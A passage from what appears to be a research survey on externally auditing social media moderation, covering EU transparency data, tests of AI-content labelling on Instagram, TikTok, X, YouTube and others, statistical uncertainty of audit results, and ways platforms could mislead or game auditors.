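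The researchers found no meaningful change around the elections. They also checked whether platforms had dealt with election posts later, and found signs of this only on LinkedIn. On 11 September, LinkedIn reported an unusually large number of decisions against comments containing election misinformation, which users had posted about 45 days earlier. The researchers could identify these decisions only because LinkedIn had chosen the specific category for harm to elections. TikTok suspended many accounts at once on 10 May, but its statements were too general to show whether the suspensions were related to the elections.

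The lack of change is weak evidence that the platforms did nothing. Some preventive measures do not produce statements, and on average about 41% of a platform's statements used a catch-all category that could include election cases. The database also does not show how many violating posts there were, so if election falsehoods doubled while removals stayed level, recall would halve but the number of statements would not change.

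Some entries are plainly wrong. TikTok submitted about 12,000 statements in which it apparently moderated posts before users published them. X reported that people made 99% of its decisions, with no delay, even though most of the cases involved synthetic media, which is hard to identify by hand.

### Recall as platforms report it

Since July 2025, the largest platforms have had to use a standard template for their transparency reports. The European Commission says the template's categories now match those in the database, so that outsiders can compare the reports with the database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares them for the second half of 2025 and finds large gaps. YouTube reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, not counting advertisements, but the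 database contained only 170,000. X reported 20.9 million such actions, and the database contained none.

The template also asks for the accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation. The table gives the overall figures for five platforms.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| TikTok | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
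| X | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| YouTube (without advertisements) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.0015 |

YouTube's high accuracy and very low recall are compatible, because accuracy can stay high when violations are rare, even if the software misses nearly all of them. The low recall may also mean that YouTube counts missed violations differently from other companies.

Singh and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot verify such figures, because platforms calculate them from private data. X's reported recall of 0.99 is therefore not good evidence that it catches more violations than Bluesky, where outsiders measured 0.22.

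## Testing whether platforms label AI-generated media

Audits of AI labels can have a more reliable ground truth than audits of hate speech. In the Twitter study, native speakers often disagreed about whether a tweet was hateful. Auditors who test AI labels can generate the test files themselves, so they know the files are AI-generated and only have to upload them, wait and look for a label.

Auditors who generate their own test files know the files are AI-made, but whether a file needs a label depends on the platform's rules, which may cover a realistic video but not a cartoon. Auditors can mostly avoid this question by making photorealistic files. But a test made up entirely of AI files measures only recall, the share of those files that the platform labels.

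### From the generator to the label

An AI image generator can label a file as AI-generated by writing a "digital source type" into its metadata, using a vocabulary from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), an industry standards body. It can also put the same information in a C2PA Content Credential, or add an invisible watermark such as Google's SynthID. Some tools add only a visible logo, so their images have no machine-readable signal even before they are posted to a platform such as Instagram.

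Users may remove a file's metadata, deliberately or by taking a screenshot. In its March 2026 audit, Indicator also found that whether a file got a label depended partly on the device used to upload it, perhaps because some devices or apps drop metadata.

The platform has to look for the right kind of signal in an uploaded file. IPTC used Indicator's March results to work out which signals three of the platforms were reading.

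| Platform | Meta AI files (IPTC metadata) | OpenAI files (C2PA) | Google files (C2PA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Recognised some | Apparently not read | Apparently not read |
| LinkedIn | Not read | Recognised | Recognised |
| Pinterest | Recognised | Recognised | Not recognised |

Google and OpenAI both follow the C2PA standard, but they used different versions of it, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's simpler one. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) quotes Meta's announcement that it was building tools to read both IPTC and C2PA signals, but Instagram seemed to read only IPTC signals. IPTC recommends that AI companies include both in every file.

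A platform may also read a signal without telling users. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. An outsider who sees no label therefore cannot tell whether the platform read the data.

Finally, the platform may strip the signal from the copy it publishes, so anyone who downloads that copy and posts it elsewhere passes on an unmarked file. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a Content Credential and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, but viewers had to open the description to see this, and the wording did not mention AI. One video is too few to estimate a labelling rate,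 but the test showed that a valid credential did not guarantee a label on any of the other seven platforms.

### Indicator's two audits

Mantzarlis and Dutta of Indicator reported a much larger test in an audit dated 23 October 2025. Over three weeks, they published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%.

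Pinterest had the highest labelling rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its in-app tool. Google's and Meta's platforms often failed to label content from the companies' own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said that AI labelling was still a work in progress.

The March 2026 audit used more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the AI content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, and Google had begun to add C2PA metadata more consistently.

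According to IPTC's analysis, LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta, so its 67% score implies that about a third of the files came from Meta. If half of them had, LinkedIn would have scored 50% with the same software. Pinterest also scored 67%, but it missed Google's files instead. Instagram's low score is weak evidence of how hard the images were to recognise as AI. If Instagram was not reading C2PA data, it would have missed even a perfectly marked file from Google or OpenAI.

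### Seventeen files on four platforms

Rijsbosch and colleagues used fewer files but more tools. On 21 September 2026 they asked each of ten AI tools for a "hyperrealistic" image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools could not make both, which left 17 files. Before uploading the files, they checked each one for signals with a metadata viewer, the public C2PA checker and the verification tools of OpenAI and Google. Fifteen files had a machine-readable signal. The other two, both from Luma, had only a visible watermark.

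They then posted the files publicly from an empty account with standard settings, checked for automatic labels after 24 hours and deleted the posts. They posted only the videos to YouTube. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

| Tool | Machine-readable signals | Instagram | TikTok | X | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | C2PA, SynthID | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
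| Grok | C2PA | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| CapCut | C2PA | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| OpenAI | C2PA; SynthID on the image | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Adobe | C2PA | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Runway | C2PA, SynthID | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | – |
| Meta AI | Other metadata | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | – |
| HappyHorse | Other metadata | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
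| Kling AI | Other metadata | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Luma | None | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| All tools | | 14 of 17 (82%) | 10 of 17 (59%) | 7 of 17 (41%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |

Excluding the Luma files leaves 52 uploads that had a signal to read, and the platforms labelled 34 of them (65%).

X labelled every file from Gemini, Grok, OpenAI and Runway and none from the other six tools, though two of those six also used C2PA. TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata, and it labelled several files that had it, but not the two from OpenAI.

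This also limits what we can conclude from the percentages. If a platform cannot read one tool's format, it will probably miss every file from that tool, so an auditor would learn more by adding ten new tools than by making ten more images with Gemini. The 59 uploads also came from one account on one day, which may have affected how the platforms treated them.

Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their posts, where the platforms allowed it, and repeated the checks. Most of the original signals were gone. Those that Google's and OpenAI's tools could detect had generally survived, as watermarks are designed to, because they are part of the picture and not attached to the file. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added its own signal to downloaded files, as both metadata and a Content Credential, so a labelled TikTok video saved and reposted on Instagram would carry a signal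 that Instagram could read. Some of the YouTube downloads also had C2PA signals.

### Why the rates do not form a trend

Audits found labelling rates of 33% in October 2025 and 61% in September 2026. Rijsbosch and colleagues see improvement but warn against comparing the audits directly because their methods differ. For example, Indicator tested LinkedIn and Pinterest, while Rijsbosch and colleagues tested X.

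The choice of AI tool makes an even larger difference. On the same day in September, the platforms labelled all seven uploads from Gemini but only one of seven from Kling. An auditor who used only Gemini would have reported a labelling rate of 100%, compared with 14% for one who used only Kling.

A fairer comparison includes only the platforms in both 2026 audits and, from the September audit, only the files from the three companies whose tools Indicator used in March.

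| Platform | March 2026 | September 2026, all tools | September 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% | 5 of 5 |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% | 3 of 5 |
| YouTube | About half | 63% | 1 of 2 |

Instagram's improvement looks real. In March it seemed to ignore C2PA data, but in September it labelled every file that contained C2PA data, including those from Google and OpenAI. The simplest explanation is that Meta began reading C2PA signals on Instagram during those six months, although a new detector could have had the same effect.

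The evidence for TikTok and YouTube is weaker. TikTok apparently ignored Meta's metadata in March but labelled the one Meta image in September. YouTube may have got worse in one respect, as it labelled all of OpenAI's content in March but missed the OpenAI video in September. However, that video came from OpenAI's playground, a developer site that may mark files differently from the tools Indicator used.

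Labelling rates can also rise without any change at the platforms, because they depend on what the AI companies put in the files. When Google began adding C2PA metadata more consistently, platforms that already read it could label more of Google's images. The same could happen after 2 December 2026, the date from which the AI Act's marking duty applies to generators already on the market. To tell whether the platforms or the files have changed, auditors could keep their old test files and upload them again alongside new ones. If a platform now labels a file from March that it missed at the time, the platform has changed its labelling.

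### Metadata or a trained detector?

Most of these tests measure how well platforms read signals that mark content as AI-generated, which is much easier than recognising AI content from the pixels. Until recently, auditors had little else to test. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that social media platforms had not widely deployed tools that detect AI from patterns in an image or video, and that these tools had proved unreliable.

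YouTube then began using something of this kind, announcing "new internal signals" from May 2026 in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. If a creator does not say whether a video uses AI and YouTube's systems detect significant photorealistic AI, YouTube adds a label. The company does not explain what the signals are, and the announcement gives no recall or false positive rate.

In the September uploads, YouTube labelled the Luma video and Instagram labelled the Luma image, although neither file had a machine-readable signal. Both platforms must have used something else, possibly a trained detector or software that recognises Luma's visible watermark. Cropping out the watermark and uploading the files again would help to show which.

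The HappyHorse and Kling videos both had visible watermarks and the same type of AI tag in their metadata. Instagram and YouTube labelled the HappyHorse video but not the Kling one, so the platforms probably did not rely on the tag alone.

YouTube's rules could help an auditor identify the source of a label. Creators can remove a label if they think YouTube's systems were wrong, but not if the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or has C2PA metadata showing it is entirely AI-generated. An auditor could therefore try to remove each label from a test account they own. If YouTube allows it, the label probably came from its internal system. Some labels also name their source, with wording such as "Info from OpenAI".

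A proper test of the detector would use files with no provenance signals. An auditor could make 100 videos with various AI tools, strip the metadata, crop out any logos and check that no known watermark remained. The share the platform labelled would be the detector's recall. Uploading 100 real videos prepared in the same way would give its false positive rate. None of the upload audits so far has done this, so there is no independent estimate of either figure for YouTube's system.

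Tests of whether platforms label AI-generated media should also include altered files, since people who want to deceive others will try to evade detection. In August 2026, Indicator looked for AI detectors from 13 companies, found six, and fooled five of them.

### Deepfakes in public posts

Upload tests show what platforms do with files that come straight from a generator. But people who post fakes may have edited them, removed the signals that mark them as AI-generated, or used a tool that never added any. To find out how often those posts get labels, researchers have to sample public posts and judge which ones are AI-generated, without the certainty they have in an upload test.

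The group AI Forensics tested labelling on TikTok and Instagram in June 2025. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags, such as #health and #trump, in Germany, Poland and Spain. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and only around half of those had any disclosure. On Instagram they found just 13 AI posts, three of which (23%) had a label. Instagram's web version did not show AI labels, so an audit on a desktop computer would have found none. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that Instagram has since fixed this.

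AI Forensics also found that most labels came from the people who posted the content. In a follow-up on TikTok accounts that mass-produce AI videos, creators had labelled 30% of the posts and disclosed the use of AI in the captions of another 12%, while TikTok had labelled only 1%.

Rijsbosch and colleagues collected a larger and more recent sample. At the end of August 2026, they used new accounts to search Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for 20 keywords. Fifteen related to the DSA's systemic risks, such as "war", "migrants" and "police", and five were about AI, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". The searches returned 10,722 posts, from which they randomly selected 500, 125 from each platform.

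Three of the researchers annotated the sample. They first marked a post as generated or manipulated only if it showed clear signs, such as impossible shadows or garbled text. They then applied the Commission's deepfake criteria, saying yes when in doubt. All three judged the first 50 posts, and two of them judged each of the rest. On whether a post was a deepfake, the pairs agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68. That kappa is higher than the 0.50 in the Twitter study, but the annotators' judgments are still much less certain than knowing a file is AI-generated because you made it yourself.

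They identified 177 posts as at least partly generated or manipulated, and 75 of those as deepfakes. Of the 43 deepfakes from the risk-related keywords, 14 (33%) had an AI label. Across the whole sample, deepfakes with view counts had a median of 160,000 views. The deepfakes included fabricated war footage and many fake scenes with politicians.

The 33% is not the recall of the platforms' automatic detection, because creators may have added some of the 14 labels. In the full collection, creators had added 42% of the AI labels on Instagram and 37% on TikTok. X and YouTube do not show who added a label. If creators added five of the 14 labels (a hypothetical number), the platforms would have found at most nine of the other 38 deepfakes, or 24%.

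The annotators probably missed some of the most convincing fakes too. Five posts had an AI label even though the annotators had classified them as "unclear" or as showing no signs of AI. The platform may have detected a signal that the annotators could not see. Fakes that both the annotators and the platform missed do not appear in the figures, so the true labelling rate could be lower than 33%.

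Platforms labelled a much larger share of the AI posts that researchers found through AI keywords than of other AI posts. Someone who writes "madewithai" in a caption is probably more willing to declare that the video is AI-generated and less likely to remove its metadata. Studies that search only for AI hashtags are therefore likely to overestimate how often platforms label deceptive posts.

A platform may act against synthetic media without labelling it. Of the decisions on synthetic media that Instagram reported to the EU's database between January 2025 and September 2026, 99.97% were removals or demotions. The sample could not include fakes that Instagram had already deleted, and any that it had only demoted would have counted as unlabelled. However, only four of the deepfakes had disappeared when the researchers checked again two to four weeks later.

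Some labels are also easy to overlook. In the full collection, 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and 18% of those on YouTube appeared only in the post's description. The audit counted them as labels, although many viewers would never open the description.

### Real photographs with AI labels

None of the upload tests included authentic photographs or videos, so they could not detect false labels. *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms* (Kuipers, 2025) provides a rare measurement of precision, but it reflects a different kind of error.

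Kuipers collected more than 12,000 videos with AI hashtags and checked 308 from YouTube Shorts and 308 from TikTok against each platform's labelling rules. Half of each sample had a label.

| Platform | Label needed and present | Label present but not needed | Label needed but missing | No label needed or present | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube Shorts | 49 | 105 | 29 | 125 | 32% |
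| TikTok | 151 | 3 | 74 | 80 | 98% |

YouTube's precision was very low because it labeled clearly unrealistic videos, which its rules did not require it to do. All but one of its unnecessary labels were on such videos. Kuipers did not find that YouTube had mistaken ordinary footage for AI.

The difference between the platforms also depends on how Kuipers interpreted their rules. Kuipers understood TikTok's rules to require labels on clearly unrealistic AI videos, so labels on such videos counted as correct there. Stanusch and colleagues quote a TikTok rule that requires labels only on realistic content. Under that interpretation, TikTok's precision could be much lower, but it would have far fewer misses, because 85% of the 74 videos with missing labels were clearly unrealistic.

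The September 2026 sample gives a rough idea of how common false labels might be. Rijsbosch and colleagues did not classify 323 of their 500 posts as generated or manipulated, and five of these had AI labels. The false positive rate would be about 1.5% if all five were authentic and zero if they were all convincing fakes.

Mislabelling even 1.5% of authentic posts could matter, because most posts are authentic. If one post in ten were AI-generated, and a platform labelled 60% of those and 1.5% of the rest, almost one label in five would be wrong.

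Meta changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI info" after photographers complained that it was mislabelling real photos, according to the marketing company SocialPilot's *How LinkedIn, Instagram, YouTube, and TikTok Are Downranking AI Slop*. *YouTube Mistakenly Penalizes Popular Science Channel Kurzgesagt For AI-Generated Slop* (Kotzer, 2026) reports a related mistake involving YouTube's measures against mass-produced AI videos rather than its AI label. Complaints like these are evidence that errors happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

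A label can give a false impression even when the detector works correctly. Meta's rules, as Stanusch and colleagues quote them, allow a label when a signal shows that someone edited an image with AI. If a photographer uses an AI tool to remove a lamp post from a genuine picture, the metadata may correctly record the edit, but viewers may conclude that the whole scene is fake. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) explains that C2PA records a file's history but does not prove that its content is true. More detailed metadata could make the label more precise. According to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), a draft of the EU's code of practice encouraged AI companies to record what kind of change their tools had made.

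People often have little recourse when a platform wrongly labels their work as AI-generated. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, with a process for appealing such labels. TikTok told users they could not remove an automatic label. The study covered policies from the spring of 2025, before YouTube introduced its internal system and let creators overrule it.

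Auditors could measure false labels using photographs they took themselves, since they would be as sure of their origin as they are with files they generated. They could upload each photograph unedited, then with ordinary colour correction, and then with a small AI edit. An AI label on either of the first two versions would be a clear error. The third is harder to judge, because knowing exactly how a picture was made does not settle how much AI editing justifies a label.

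## What results from outside can and cannot establish

An outside test can prove that a moderation system makes a certain kind of mistake. It is weaker evidence of how often the system makes that mistake across a whole platform, and provides very little evidence of why. Auditors sometimes conflate these claims. When Instagram left up 85 self-harm posts, for example, Digitalt Ansvar inferred that the company had chosen not to use the available technology.

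### Failures and matched pairs

A single failure disproves a claim that allows no exceptions. If a platform says that it removes every graphic image of self-harm, one image that stays up refutes it. No number of successes would prove the claim, because nobody can try every possible post. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about AI systems in general, that queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out.

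Disproving a claimed rate takes more than one failure. If a platform says it catches 90% of graphic self-harm posts, a single miss is consistent with that claim. But if each of the 20 posts in Digitalt Ansvar's most explicit round had independently had a 90% chance of removal, the chance of all 20 staying up would have been 0.1 to the 20th power, which is practically zero. The platform could still reply that its 90% refers to all such posts, including public ones from established accounts, while the test covered only private posts from new accounts.

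Matched pairs can also show what causes a difference in treatment. The 110 pairs that Shukla and colleagues sent to Twitch were enough to identify slurs as the cause, because Twitch treated repeated messages consistently.

Testing a less consistent system requires more pairs. Global Witness tested TikTok with 14 pairs of election videos, and TikTok approved three in English and eight in Irish. The evidence of a language gap is strongest if the three videos approved in English were also approved in Irish, which leaves five approved only in Irish. If language made no difference, each of those five would have been just as likely to be approved only in English, and all five would go the same way about 6% of the time (2 chances in 32). Researchers conventionally want 5% or less, so the result falls just short of that threshold even under the most favourable assumption.

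### How uncertain a percentage is

Rijsbosch and colleagues found that four platforms labelled 36 of 59 AI-generated uploads, or 61%. Another 59 uploads would probably have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: if auditors repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval is a common choice for small samples:

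(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.61), n is the number of tests (59) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.60 ± 0.12, or about 48% to 72%. The same researchers found 43 deepfakes through searches on risky topics, 14 of which had labels, and the interval for that rate is about 20% to 47%.

The formula assumes that the results are independent, meaning that one result does not help to predict another. The uploads do not meet this condition because they consisted of only 17 different files, each sent to three or four platforms. If a file has no machine-readable signal, every platform is more likely to miss it, so four misses of that file are not four separate pieces of evidence.

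Files from the same AI tool also tend to get the same result. Seven of the tools produced both an image and a video, and the researchers posted both on Instagram, TikTok and X, making 21 pairs. In 18 pairs, the platform labelled both files or missed both. About 12 would have matched by chance, given how often each platform labelled these files. The second file from a tool therefore added little information.

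If every file from a given tool had the same result everywhere, the test would amount to ten observations, one per tool, and the interval around 61% would run from about 32% to 84%. The results were not that uniform, so the real uncertainty is somewhere between the two intervals. All the uploads also came from one account on one day. If TikTok treats new accounts differently, that would have affected every TikTok result, and an interval would not account for it.

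The 43 deepfakes were separate posts from a random sample, so it is more reasonable to assume that they are independent. But the researchers drew that sample from search results for 15 keywords, and took the same number of posts from each platform regardless of its size. The interval of 20% to 47% therefore applies to deepfakes that such searches return, not to all deepfakes on the four platforms. Rijsbosch and colleagues say that their figures are not platform-wide rates.

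Comparisons between platforms are even less reliable. For AI-generated posts and deepfakes from those searches, labelling rates ranged from 20% to 50% across the four platforms. There were only 43 deepfakes in total, an average of about 11 per platform. If a platform labelled four of 11, the 95% confidence interval would be 15% to 65%, so much of the apparent difference between platforms could be due to chance.

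To estimate a platform-wide rate, an auditor needs either a random sample of all posts or the share of each kind of post. Twitch's AutoMod caught 41% of the hateful DynaHate messages but less than 7% of those in the two implicit-hate datasets. If four fifths of the hate on Twitch resembled DynaHate and the rest was implicit, AutoMod would catch about 34% of it. With the proportions reversed, it would catch about 14%, and the audit cannot show which figure is closer to the true rate.

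### When a test detects nothing

A result of zero still leaves some uncertainty. If a platform removes none of n independent test posts, the highest removal rate that is reasonably compatible with the result is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from asking what true rate p would give a 5% chance of seeing no removals at all:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For Digitalt Ansvar's 85 posts, the upper limit is 3/85, or 3.5%. For the 20 most explicit posts, it is about 15%. Instagram could therefore have been removing one in ten posts as explicit as those 20, and the test could still have produced the same result.

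The rule also applies to perfect results. Twitch missed none of the 110 messages with added slurs, so its miss rate for such messages is probably below 2.7%. Both calculations assume that the results are independent of one another. Digitalt Ansvar's posts came from ten connected accounts, so if Instagram applied lighter checks to the whole network, the 85 posts would be closer to one observation than to 85.

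### Why precision collapses when violations are rare

Nearly half of the messages in the Twitch audit were hateful, far more than in an ordinary chat. Precision, the share of flagged messages that are actually hateful, would therefore be lower in an ordinary chat, even if the filter's error rates on hateful and harmless messages stayed the same.

Suppose viewers send 100,000 messages, of which 1% (1,000) are hateful. With a recall of 22%, AutoMod blocks 220 of them. Its true negative rate was 84%, so it also blocks 16% of the 99,000 acceptable messages, which is 15,840. Precision is then

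220 ÷ (220 + 15,840) = 1.4%

AutoMod's precision on the test data was 56%, meaning that 56% of the messages it blocked were hateful. In a chat where hateful messages are much rarer, a moderator checking the queue would have to read about 73 messages to find each hateful one. To keep a precision of 56% there, AutoMod would have to block fewer than two in every thousand acceptable messages.

The table repeats the calculation with the error rates from each dataset.

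| Source of the error rates | Hateful messages blocked | Acceptable messages blocked | Precision at 1% hateful | Precision in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 190 | 8,910 | 2.1% | 42% |
| DynaHate | 410 | 40,590 | 1.0% | 54% |
| ToxiGen | 70 | 1,980 | 3.4% | 86% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 60 | 2,970 | 2.0% | 70% |
| All four | 220 | 15,840 | 1.4% | 56% |

These figures don't estimate AutoMod's precision on Twitch, partly because the acceptable test messages were unusually difficult. People wrote the DynaHate ones to fool classifiers, and many of the others mention minority groups or sensitive subjects. Ordinary viewers mostly write things like "nice shot", which AutoMod presumably blocks far less often. If it blocked only 0.5% of ordinary messages (an invented rate), there would be 495 false alarms instead of 15,840, and precision would be 31%. The share of hateful messages is also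 an assumption. It was 0.29% in the 2022 Twitter sample, and using that share would lower precision.

The calculation does show that nobody can carry the 56% over to a live chat.

### Two pipelines, one result

Suppose an auditor uploads 100 violating posts to each of two platforms, and after 24 hours each platform has removed 40.

Platform A has a weak classifier. It recognised 40 of the posts and removed them immediately, and it gave the other 60 low scores.

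Platform B has a good classifier that recognised 90 of the posts and sent them all to human reviewers. The reviewers had time to judge 50, of which they removed 40 and wrongly approved 10. The other 40 are still in the queue.

The auditor measures a recall of 40% on both platforms. But Platform A needs a better classifier, while Platform B needs more reviewers or has to let its software remove the clearest cases. An auditor who advised both companies to improve their AI would be wrong about Platform B.

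Waiting would help the auditor tell the two platforms apart. If Platform B's reviewers keep removing four in five of the posts they review, they will eventually take down 72 of the 100, while Platform A will stay at 40. But a third platform might have a classifier as good as Platform B's and a threshold so high that the software acts on only 40 posts. The auditor could not distinguish that platform from Platform A, however long they waited.

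Other clues can narrow down the cause, although none is conclusive.

| Possible cause | What happens inside | Clue from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The classifier gives a violating post a low score | The platform also misses much more blatant versions of the post |
| Threshold | The score is high but just below the level for action | The platform catches slightly more blatant versions |
| Policy | The rules allow the post or make an exception for it | The written rules, or the company's reply to the auditor |
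| Reviewer | Software flags the post and a person approves it | The platform treats near-identical new posts differently |
| Delay | The post is waiting for review | The post disappears later |

A system that catches blatant versions of the same content but misses subtle ones may have a high threshold, but it could equally have a model that relies on obvious features. Auditors have distinguished between these explanations only where they could see scores, as with the commercial moderation APIs and Bluesky's published rules.

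Black-box testers cannot examine each component separately to trace a fault to its source, which Casper and colleagues list as a basic weakness of the method. With only inputs and outputs, testers cannot even tell whether a filter sits in front of the model. The Twitch auditors discovered such a filter only because they also had AutoMod's moderation log.

### The bouncer problem

The reason that a platform gives for removing a post could help an auditor to locate the fault, but only if it is true.

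*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares an online service to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour. Because this is illegal, he hides it by telling one man that white shoes are not allowed. The man can check that he is wearing white shoes and was turned away, but not whether the bouncer lets in other people wearing them.

Software can automatically hide that it used a feature it is forbidden to use. It first makes its decision using the feature, then constructs a second model that ignores the feature but gives the same answer in this one case, and explains that model instead. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a user with a single explanation cannot detect the deception. A suitable second model is also easy to find, because half of all possible yes-or-no models that ignore the feature agree with any one decision.

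An auditor can expose a false explanation only by finding two cases that match on every legitimate feature but have different outcomes. For example, a platform might tell an auditor that it removed a post about Muslims because a link in it broke the spam rules. The auditor could then publish the same post with the same link, but about another religion. If that post stays up, the link cannot be the whole reason for the removal.

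Such pairs can be hard to find. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on data about loan applicants and swapped sensitive details between the applicants. Swapping all four details, which included age and foreign nationality, changed the decision in only 4.25% of cases on average. They estimated that a user would need about 160 pairs to be 99% confident that a service was not discriminating on these details, and 2,555 pairs to test only the detail that combined sex and personal status. A service can prevent testing on this scale by limiting a user's queries or banning the account. Twitch's bans forced Shukla and colleagues to create 30 developer accounts, although they suspect the bans came from ordinary anti-fraud measures rather than an attempt to stop the audit.

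The paper proves that a service could lie about the reason for a decision, but it doesn't show that any platform does. When a stated reason doesn't fit a removal, the simpler explanation in most cases is that the reason is vague or mistaken. Still, an auditor who treats the stated reason as the cause of a removal is trusting the platform to have reported it accurately.

### Special treatment for auditors

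A platform could also give auditors better results than it gives everyone else. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) describes a platform that uses a fair model during the audit and then switches to a more accurate but possibly unfair one. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the platform runs two models at once, one for users and one for the auditor.

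It may not have to change many answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate the minimum for an audit that compares two groups:

answers to change = (true gap − allowed gap) × size of the smaller group

An auditor might submit 200 acceptable posts about Muslims and 200 about Christians, and allow the removal rates to differ by up to five percentage points. Suppose the platform would normally remove 24 of the posts about Muslims (12%) and 12 of the posts about Christians (6%), a gap of six points. If it recognises the test, it can restore two of the posts about Muslims, which narrows the gap to five points, and pass.

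One defence is to include some "canaries", test items for which the auditor already knows the platform's normal answer, perhaps from an earlier query through an ordinary account. If the platform changes m of n answers and cannot recognise the k canaries, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

With two changed answers among 400 and five canaries, that is only 2.5%.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the real test inside a larger one. The platform first classifies a large set of items and commits to its answers. The auditor then retrieves the answers for a smaller random selection, using encryption that prevents the platform from learning which items were chosen. To be reasonably sure of passing, the platform has to falsify answers throughout the large set, including enough extra to allow for an unlucky selection. In the researchers' simulations, the method often roughly doubled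 the chance of detection. The chance remained very small on a dataset of tweets annotated for hate speech, even with 50 canaries, because the smallest language group made up only 8% of the items. The method would therefore give the least protection to speakers of small languages, whom moderation may already serve badly.

The method requires the platform's cooperation, so it suits a regulator that can impose it rather than a campaign group with a few Instagram accounts. Campaign groups do have the advantage of being able to test without announcing it, but a new account with no followers that uploads 17 synthetic files in a day is easy to notice. The platform's anti-spam systems may treat that account differently even if nobody intends to influence an audit.

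*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) reviews the other defences, which include comparing the platform's answers with an independent source and requiring cryptographic proof of fairness. It also points out that researchers in this area assume the platform may cheat but the auditor can be trusted. Auditors can be wrong or dishonest too, which is a good reason for them to publish their test material and results.

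### Fixing only what auditors test

Publishing the test material creates another problem, because the platform can then correct those cases and nothing else. This may happen without any plan to deceive. If reviewers remove an auditor's images after a report appears, the platform may add them to its list of known files and catch later copies without getting better at recognising new images.

A follow-up audit can mix old and new test items to check whether a platform has only learned to recognize the old ones individually. If the platform catches 95 of 100 old images but only 45 of 100 new ones of the same kind, it probably has. An auditor who reused only the old images would report a large improvement.

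Meta's handling of scam advertisements in Japan shows how such a gap can arise. Its public Ad Library lets anyone search the advertisements on its platforms. According to a Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2025), Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users most often searched for to find scams. They then ran these searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. Internal documents described the aim as making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

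The deletions were real, since the advertisements disappeared from Facebook and Instagram as well as from the library. But suppose there were 1,000 scam advertisements, the popular searches found 100 of them, and Meta deleted 90 of those. The searches would then find 90% fewer scam advertisements, even though the total had fallen by only 9%.

According to Identity Week, Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone denied that the company had set out to mislead anyone. Stone said that fewer scam advertisements in the library mean fewer on the platform, and that the company's wider efforts had reduced scams overall, with users reporting 50% fewer. The first argument is only partly true, because once staff clean up the results of particular searches, those results no longer represent the rest of the library. User reports are better evidence because they do not depend on what regulators search for.

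An official measure can become a target in a similar way. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, consider a regulator that runs a classifier on the posts a platform recommends and requires their average harm score to be at most 0.20. If one version of a harmful post scores 0.85 and another, with a different caption or wording, scores 0.10, the platform could recommend only harmful posts, in their low-scoring versions, and pass with an average of 0.10.

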